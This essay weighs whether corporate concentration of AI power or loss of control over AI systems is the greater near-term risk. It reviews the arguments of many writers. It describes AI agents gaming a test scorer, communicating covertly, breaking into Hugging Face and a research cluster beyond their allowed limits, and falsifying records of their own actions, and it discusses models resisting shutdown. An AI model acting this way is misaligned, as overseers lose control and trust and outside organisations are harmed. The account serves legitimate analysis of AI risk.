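# Is corporate control of AI a greater near-term risk than AI itself?

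## What is being compared

Lawmakers and the public have two competing worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that a handful of companies will control the most capable systems and, through them, much else. The other is that the systems will act against human intentions, whoever owns them. The dispute over which worry deserved priority flared up on 30 November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined federal legislation for the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may outstrip people. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory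 capture", meaning rules that only giant companies can afford to follow, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The politics site Political Wire, in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), likewise suggested that the companies might simply want to strengthen their position and block competitors. The timing did not help Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading only two weeks earlier, after what The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, described as the biggest initial offering in history.

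### The two claims

Claim one is that, over the next few years, control of AI by a few companies is more likely to cause grave harm than AI systems acting on their own. Claim two is that AI systems acting on their own are more likely to cause it. Grave harm here means harm on the scale of a whole society, such as very large numbers of deaths or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. If smaller harms counted, claim one would clearly be true, because companies overcharge and mislead customers every day.

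Few people who worry about corporate control assert exactly claim one. The plainest version is the headline of Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026), which ranks executives as the AI threat people should fear most, though the article's summary also calls for better AI safety and independent oversight. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, is more careful. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026), he called corporate control over AI agents an "equally dangerous threat" when compared with hacking by those agents. The programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if AI becomes extremely powerful, rules that reserve full access for a few firms could do more damage than the danger they address. Sacks need not hold claim one, because someone who thought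 both dangers exaggerated could still make his complaint about costs to startups.

The other camp is just as mixed. In a post of 14 September 2026, Altman warned both that AI might take the future out of human hands and that one person or firm might gain too much power, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Some of the people who most fear AI systems also criticize the firms. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and consider Amodei's plan far too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that a company could game mandatory risk reports without much difficulty, and quotes Amodei's own statement that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

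Many people believe in both dangers. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that laws for a few leading AI companies may be necessary, but add that such laws would do little about market concentration or surveillance. The two claims conflict only over which danger is greater. The ranking matters because lawmakers have limited time and a measure against one danger may worsen the other.

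### Who or what does the harm

Arguments about "AI risk" run together harms with different authors. A workable way to sort them is to ask whose purpose the harm served.

Personal AI agents now buy products, send emails and make reservations for their users. According to von Thun, a company that runs them could charge unreasonable commissions, harvest commercial data and manipulate consumers. In each case the software would be working exactly as its owner wants. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, and it also assumes that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Total corporate control therefore depends on AI systems being obedient, and holders of claim two doubt that they will be. The paper also separates company leaders from heads of government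 and assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, so its estimate covers more than corporate control.

Harm may instead come from misuse, in which a criminal, a terrorist group or a hostile state uses someone else's system for its own ends. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware. Amodei's standard examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists misuse, loss of control and economic disruption as separate risks. Of these, only loss of control supports claim two. Misuse falls under neither claim, but it strongly affects policy, because fear of it is a main reason for keeping powerful models out of general circulation, which leaves them with their owners.

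Harm can also serve no person's purpose, when an AI system does something nobody asked for. *Is AI development outpacing human control?* in Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A better-known case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal grant that the agents communicated surreptitiously, violated instructions and covered up cheating, but see little evidence that they acted "of their own volition". That doubt matters less than it seems to, because an AI system can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, without having a will or consciousness.

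An objection that is harder to answer is that poor programming and bad security cause such incidents, which would make them the company's fault. That may well be true, but claim one, as its defenders usually put it, is about domination by the owner, which is a different problem from carelessness.

### "Near-term" and "greater"

Writers use "near-term" for anything from the present to about a decade ahead. Von Thun writes about products already on sale. Altman, on ChatGPT's anniversary, talked about the next four years. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The estimate by nonplus covers superintelligence arriving at any time this century, a period too long to count as near-term in the ordinary sense.

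"Near-term" can reasonably mean the next five years, roughly to the end of 2031. That is long enough for several generations of models and at least one serious attempt at legislation, but short enough that today's companies and laws will still shape the outcome. A one-year window would favour claim one, since a company can exploit a captive user with the technology it already has, while a twenty-year window would let claim two include systems that do not exist yet.

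A danger should count as near-term if either the harm or the last good chance to prevent it comes within five years. If a licensing law passed in 2027 made a few firms too powerful to challenge, and they abused that power only in 2040, the mistake would still date from 2027. The same applies to a model that is released in 2029 and cannot be recalled, even if it does no harm until later.

"Greater" can mean more likely, more severe, sooner or harder to undo, so two people could agree on the probability and severity of two risks and still disagree about which is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm A has a 20% chance of happening within five years and would do 10 units of damage, while harm B has a 1% chance and would do 1,000 units. Harm A is 20 times more likely, but harm B has five times the expected loss (probability multiplied by damage), at 10 units compared with 2.

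Reversibility also complicates the comparison. A legislature can cap an agent's commissions or break up the firm that charges them, at least while the legislature remains stronger than the firm. Once people have lost the means to correct an AI system, by definition they have no comparable remedy. Howard would object that corporate control can also be hard to reverse, since the effects of the rules he opposes might be impossible to undo. Claims one and two concern only which source of grave harm is more likely within the window. Severity and reversibility need separate treatment because a less likely danger may still deserve more effort.

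### The vocabulary of the dispute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a 2026 example. According to Business Standard, the company said in October that the model had designed quantum circuits with no human input between attempts, and that some were at least ten times better than published designs.

A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights and let the public use the model through a chat window or other paid service. Howard's argument about power starts from the gap between the full model and the restricted service. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. The weights are easy to copy, so the developer cannot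 later recall them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Leading frontier models take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to run continuously for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform that many.

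A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that would treat every model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. He says Anthropic wrote the bill. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), he conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley in time. The imaginary data centre would cross it in about 28 hours. Thresholds can also be based on what a model can do, and Amodei prefers that kind in his November essay.

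Licensing goes further than a threshold that triggers duties, because a developer must get official permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company must before selling a medicine. A company might have to show a regulator its safety plan before starting a training run, and the regulator could refuse permission.

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. If an agency let staff on loan from OpenAI and Anthropic write its safety tests around their own products, that would be capture. Sacks uses the phrase slightly differently, to mean fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small developers cannot, which economists call a barrier to entry. A hypothetical $5 million yearly audit would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only a ten-thousandth of the revenue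 of a company that earns $50 billion. An honest regulator could impose such a cost for good reasons, so a barrier to entry is not by itself evidence of capture. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, in which case the small firms Sacks has in mind would pay nothing until they tried to reach the frontier themselves.

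Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. One example would be a system that copied itself onto computers its developer could not reach and kept running after the developer switched off the original. The September episode at OpenAI fell well short of that, since the company could still stop the training. Loss of control differs from misalignment. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

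### How the dispute began in 2023

The argument took its present shape over about eight weeks in 2023. On 16 May Altman told a United States Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Because he was a chief executive asking for licensing in his own industry, the charge of regulatory capture was almost inevitable. Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a partial answer in a post that month on governing superintelligence. They warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

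On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, also signed, which makes it hard to read the statement purely as corporate strategy. The statement proposed no policy and gave no dates or probabilities.

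In July, Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors from companies, universities and research institutes set out a policy in "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety". They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies of the models spread.

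They proposed that governments and experts set safety standards, that developers register and report their work so regulators could anticipate new developments, and that an authority enforce compliance. The first standards would include risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release. One option for enforcement was licensing, for frontier models only.

Howard answered within days. He noted that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, and argued that the scheme would give the companies it was supposed to restrain control of the world's most powerful technology.

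## The case that corporate control is the greater danger

Howard's essay began as a red-team review of the licensing proposal, meant to find ways it could go wrong. Anderljung gave him a draft of the proposal before publication, and Yo Shavit, another co-author, helped him strengthen the criticism. The essay is still one of the fullest arguments that AI safety rules could do more harm than AI.

### Howard's argument

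Howard does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. A general-purpose AI model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm.
2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model hold a large advantage over the service's customers, because they can study its inner workings, retrain it and change its weights.
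4. They can also use it to build better models, so the advantage grows.
5. Rivals who want to compete must get a full model of their own. Rich companies and governments pay to train one. Others steal the weights, bribe or blackmail employees, or work their way into the companies and agencies that control access.
6. So large a gap in power ends in violence, or in the subservience of whole societies.

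The best-supported part of Howard's argument is that full access to a model is an advantage. In mid-2023 no major commercial developer offered its weights, and customers who wanted to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purpose) had to settle for older, weaker ones. His claim that the proposed standards demand a guarantee of harmlessness is more doubtful, because a regulator could enforce every standard that Anderljung and his co-authors proposed without believing that it made a model harmless. Howard does have a reply for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model for any task, and its developer can therefore never offer the assurances that the owner of a closed model can. His prediction of violence or subservience depends on how good a guide history is.

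Howard then argues that strict licensing rules are either needless or extremely dangerous, depending on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stalls well short of superintelligence, licensing is unnecessary, and at worst it would help a few firms capture a valuable market, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would give a few companies control of it just when that matters most.

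This dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which a model is dangerous in one field, such as hacking or biology, but gives its owner no great political power. It also considers only the harms of restriction. A very powerful model in everyone's hands would be dangerous too, and Howard has to show that it would be less dangerous than a restricted one. He argues that most people are not malicious, and that society at large, equipped with the best AI, would find and counter threats better than a handful of employees could. That is plausible for software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, but less so for a new pathogen, since a virus may spread much faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. The blogger Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that it is bad when attacker and defender have the same model, and worse when the attacker's model is better.

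Howard would keep models open and regulate what people do with them rather than require licenses. Someone who caused harm with a model would be liable for it, but the model's developer generally would not. High-risk uses such as medicine would have their own rules. Developers would disclose how they built their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to say so and, in some cases, pass an audit first. Governments would directly secure dangerous equipment, such as benchtop machines that print DNA. People who fear AI itself dispute the proposal's assumption that a model does no harm until somebody uses it.

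### What has happened to his forecasts

Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time". He cited an analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1%. They set a high bar, requiring machines to do almost all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities to get their figure, a method that can make almost anything look unlikely if each estimate is a little too low.

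The forecast has seventeen years left to run, so nobody can yet call it wrong, but it is now a poor reason for legislators to wait. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently for fear that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that a letter organised by employees of frontier companies, warning that leading developers might be close to automating AI research, drew more than 1,300 signatures. Neither episode amounts to transformative AI, but they suggest that governments can face hard decisions about a model long before it can do everybody's job.

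The forecast also weakens Howard's own warning. If very powerful AI was that unlikely before 2043, so was the concentration of power he expected it to produce. In that case, a licensing law passed in 2023 would probably have been the kind of mistake he thought society could tolerate, unless it proved as hard to undo as he feared.

Howard's second forecast was that governments could not limit training compute without monitoring every personal computer, because volunteers could pool their machines. He pointed out that the world used more computing capacity for games than for AI, and that Folding@home, a science project, had already recruited home computers on a large scale. Suppose a million people each lent a graphics card that sustained 10¹³ operations a second, day and night. Together the cards would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the draft bill that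 Sacks attacked, in less than twelve days. A leading frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them more than three years. A real network would be slower, because the cards would have to keep exchanging results over home internet connections.

Howard was therefore right, at least in principle, that a low threshold would be hard to enforce against determined volunteers, but his argument has so far failed for frontier models. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million and thought that hundreds of companies could afford even a much more expensive model. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new frontier model now costs billions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A government that wanted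 to restrict the largest training runs would not have to start by policing individuals at home.

His expectation that open models would spread has proved more accurate. In July 2023 the best open models matched only the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones, though they were improving quickly. Three years later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a public letter defending open-weight AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By then open models came mainly from China, and their low prices were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

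Howard had hoped for a broad public effort, but companies did much of the work for their own reasons. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* explains that Meta could give its models away without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia sells chips in more places when there are many small developers. Open models also have not caught up everywhere. The Decoder notes that even recent ones, such as the Chinese Kimi K3, trail the leading Western models by a wide margin on tests of hacking ability.

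Rivals can also narrow the gap through distillation, which Howard did not foresee. They train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, so even restricted access lets them copy some of the ability that the restriction was supposed to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

Something like Howard's world of haves and have-nots appeared for a time in mid-2026. Zvi wrote then that more than 100 American institutions had Mythos while the public was waiting for two other new models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But no licensing law caused this. The White House had no legal power to block wider access to Mythos, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as Transformer reported. Konwinski describes another case, in which Anthropic adopted a policy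 that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Both cases support Howard's view that the owner of the best model can hold others back. But they count against his diagnosis, because the inequality he blamed on licensing arose without a licensing law, and defeating a licensing bill would not have prevented it.

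### Keeping models open

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, worries more about control of information than about violent struggles for power. In July 2025 he told a Geneva audience that the biggest danger was that AI would mediate every digital interaction (Observer, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension*, 2025). If two or three companies supplied all AI assistants, they would decide what billions of people read. With many open systems, users could choose among biases as they now choose among newspapers. This danger does not require superintelligence, which LeCun does not expect from today's language models.

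*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun has no fear of extinction from AI and worries more about regulatory capture. He says the agents in the Hugging Face incident did what their developers had asked, inside badly designed test environments, and that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. He also thinks that several AI laboratories understand cybersecurity poorly. This makes his explanation less reassuring, because a preventable accident is still likely if the people responsible do not know how to prevent it.

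LeCun went further in November 2026, when he claimed that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers of AI since GPT-2 in 2019 in order to make open models illegal and stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open models, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. LeCun has his own stake in the debate. His startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in 2026 on the premise that the industry is pursuing the wrong kind of AI, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation in October 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

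Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took a milder line that year. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that criminals can abuse open models but argues that the same is true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. In a follow-up, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the release of open models. This is an argument about which policy is safer, and a person could accept it while still thinking AI systems are the greater danger.

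Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI seriously, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He concludes that more outside scientists should be able to study the best models, because fields such as aviation and medicine became safer when people could find and correct one another's mistakes. He proposes a research commons with public and private funding and its own large-scale computing. Its budget, he admits, would not match those of the largest companies, so it would reduce their lead in knowledge more than their lead in power.

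Like Amodei's plan, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would spare small developers, because its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early critic who conceded that the bill would not end open source but thought it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. Zvi answers that no law can both let anyone publish any model in all circumstances and prevent catastrophic misuse. The remaining disagreement is whether to trust a future regulator, and Howard clearly would not.

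### If AI is a normal technology

Unlike Howard, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't assume that AI might become overwhelmingly powerful, but they rank the dangers the same way. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in charge. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting organisations to change. In August 2024, for instance, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

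Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, if that pattern holds, inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of democracy matter far more than an AI takeover, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many organisations can have powerful AI. Such policies leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks through measures such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences against attack.

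Their conclusion is more limited than claim one. They think the slow social harms would be extremely serious but probably not existential, and that a period of worse inequality or weaker democracy would count as grave harm only if people lost the ability to reverse it. They give no probability that AI will stay normal, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Their ranking depends on their forecast being right, and they advise governments to be ready to change course if it is wrong.

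They expect a long delay between what a model can do and what the economy does with it, so rapid progress on technical tests does not refute them. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with their view that the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment. The agents involved should have been confined to a test environment, and they broke into another company without any organisation having spent years adopting them.

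### Ownership as the problem

Other critics are more concerned with who owns the industry than with access to models. One is Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argues that a handful of firms already controlled the data, labour and cloud computing that modern AI depends on, and had shaped the careers and priorities of AI researchers for more than a decade. On this account, the industry was concentrated first, and that concentration produced AI as we know it. This explains better than Howard's essay why a few companies gained so much power without a licensing law.

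The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to stating claim one in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), where they call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They describe Saline township in Michigan, where officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let construction go ahead. This is good evidence that large companies can overpower a small local government, but the essay does not explain how that would lead to a threat to society's existence, and the case alone is weak evidence of one.

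Schneier and Sanders also regard the industry's talk of safety as marketing. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary, and the two writers think both companies benefit when voters believe that AI is powerful enough to need controlling. They may be right about the motive, but a company can profit from a true warning, so the motive does not settle how dangerous AI systems are.

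A second essay by Schneier and Sanders, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), describes a hypothetical AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or let managers dismiss four of every five doctors and give the remaining one five times as many patients. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier and Sanders reject pauses in AI research and federal screening of frontier models, and call for strong antitrust enforcement, taxes on profits and publicly developed AI. Their main example of public AI is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on public computers with data licensed for the purpose. These remedies would address unfair markets but would do much less about a model that behaved dangerously, whoever had built it.

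These critics see open weights as only a partial answer. Truthout argues that wider use of open models could easily coexist with government management of the frontier. Businesses everywhere would build on free models while the same few companies kept the best systems and most of the computing power. LeCun's proposal would give users more choice without making them owners.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to AI companies helping to write the rules. He believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf's main example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside safety testers who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Karpf expects that an evaluator who has the same skills as the company's engineers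 but earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Banks do have resident supervisors, but only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November call for legislation partly answers this objection, because an evaluator backed by law is harder to ignore, but it does not answer Karpf's broader objection that the industry should not design its own regulation.

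### Whether concentration needs less to go wrong

Corporate control may also seem likelier than loss of control because it needs no technical failure. A catastrophic loss of control requires an AI system that has the wrong aims, is powerful enough to act on them, and resists correction. For power to concentrate, AI must make its owners more productive, that advantage must compound, and governments must respond too slowly. This can happen without malice, and solving the alignment problem would not help, since an obedient system serves its owner better than an unreliable one.

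The usual defences against corporate power could also fail. Workers have checked powerful companies partly by threatening to strike, but that threat has little force once AI can do their jobs. If mass unemployment alerts the public to the problem, people will notice it just as they lose one of their best means of fighting it. They could still vote, but a rich enough industry might weaken any laws they won.

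This is a persuasive warning, but it does not show that concentration is the more likely danger. Each danger requires three conditions, and its probability depends on how hard they are to meet, so concentration is not more likely just because it requires no technical failure. Its first condition is easy to meet. The second is less certain than it looks, because distillation and cheap Chinese models erode the leaders' advantage, and rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder for any one group to dominate. The third requires more than slow legislation, because the companies' power would count as grave harm only if it became too entrenched for later governments to undo, and it is still far from that point. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

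## The case that AI itself is the greater danger

People who think AI itself is the greater danger doubt that it will keep obeying its owners, partly because of how developers make it.

### From training to loss of control

An AI system's aims, in this argument, are whatever its behaviour keeps working towards. Developers don't write these aims into a modern AI model. In reinforcement learning, a method they use heavily for AI agents, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This shapes what the model does without determining its aims, because quite different aims can earn the same score. About a decade ago, a program that researchers had trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, a behaviour researchers call reward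 hacking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most extreme version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than build it, and that the result can surprise them as much as the results of evolution would have surprised an observer. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and so produced people with a taste for sweetness, who later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with preferences that are just as hard to foresee.

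The comparison is inexact because nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it when they find a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all this testing happens while the system is too weak to overpower anyone. If its behaviour changed once it was strong enough, the developers would not get a second attempt.

An odd goal matters little in a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it matters more in an agent that works for days, because one mistake can lead to thousands of further actions before anybody checks. The agent's work is also harder to check. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, they had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, most of them extremely long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges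 that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors that nobody caught for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

If an AI system can plan and has an aim its developer did not intend, it has a reason to avoid being retrained or switched off, because either would leave the aim unmet. This is true of almost any aim, even if the system has no survival instinct or hostility to people. Money, computing power and access are also useful for nearly any aim, so the system has a reason to gain them too. This tendency of different aims to favour the same means is known as instrumental convergence. It isn't inevitable in practice, since a system might pursue only its immediate task, or accept correction because training made it do so. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee either in a system much more capable than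 its supervisors.

Supervisors can stop a weak AI system that resists them, but they may fail if the system is better than they are at hacking, persuasion and planning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that ability is not the same as power, and that people decide how much power to give a system. Their objection is strongest against the idea that a capable enough system would automatically control the world, and weaker when the system is good at gaining access that nobody gave it.

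If every step of this argument is correct, a company could not hold power through a superintelligence, because it would not control the system. Its chief executive would be in the same position as its customers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think no one would win a race to own the first superintelligence. Howard fears that whoever has the full model will dominate everyone else, but that assumes they can control it.

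This consequence applies only to systems strong enough to escape control, however. A company might dominate a society for years with weaker systems that nearly always obeyed it, and lose control of a stronger one later. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a company could rule permanently through a disobedient superintelligence, but not a reason to worry less about what companies do with obedient AI in the meantime.

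### How sure its defenders are

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to stop the work worldwide. But they decline to predict when someone will build it, so a reader could accept their whole book and still doubt that the disaster will come, or become unavoidable, before the end of 2031.

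Bengio is alarmed but less sure. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his co-authors argued that current ways of training agents could produce aims that conflict with human interests, including self-preservation, and that this is plausible enough to justify precautions before there is proof. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop a possible alternative he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. On his view, much of the danger comes from building agents, which developers could choose not to do.

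The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, was even more reserved. It concluded in February that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work, and it noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The report differs from Bengio's own paper partly because it had to represent experts who disagree with him, while in his paper he could argue for a policy. Both predate the events of that summer.

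### The break-ins

In early July 2026, OpenAI began running a hard cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into software inside a sealed environment and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

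METR found that about 1,200 AI agents that should not have been able to communicate with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI's staff connected it with their tests. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

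As far as METR could reconstruct, the agents were only trying to get their test answers accepted. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

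These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could see whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR found many that recognized the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the main message board beforehand soon joined the attack. No agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found at most six that considered doing so. About 7% falsified some entry in the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people.

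METR's account deserves more weight than a company's description of its own accident, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, which could also remove confidential material from what they published. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

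OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open.

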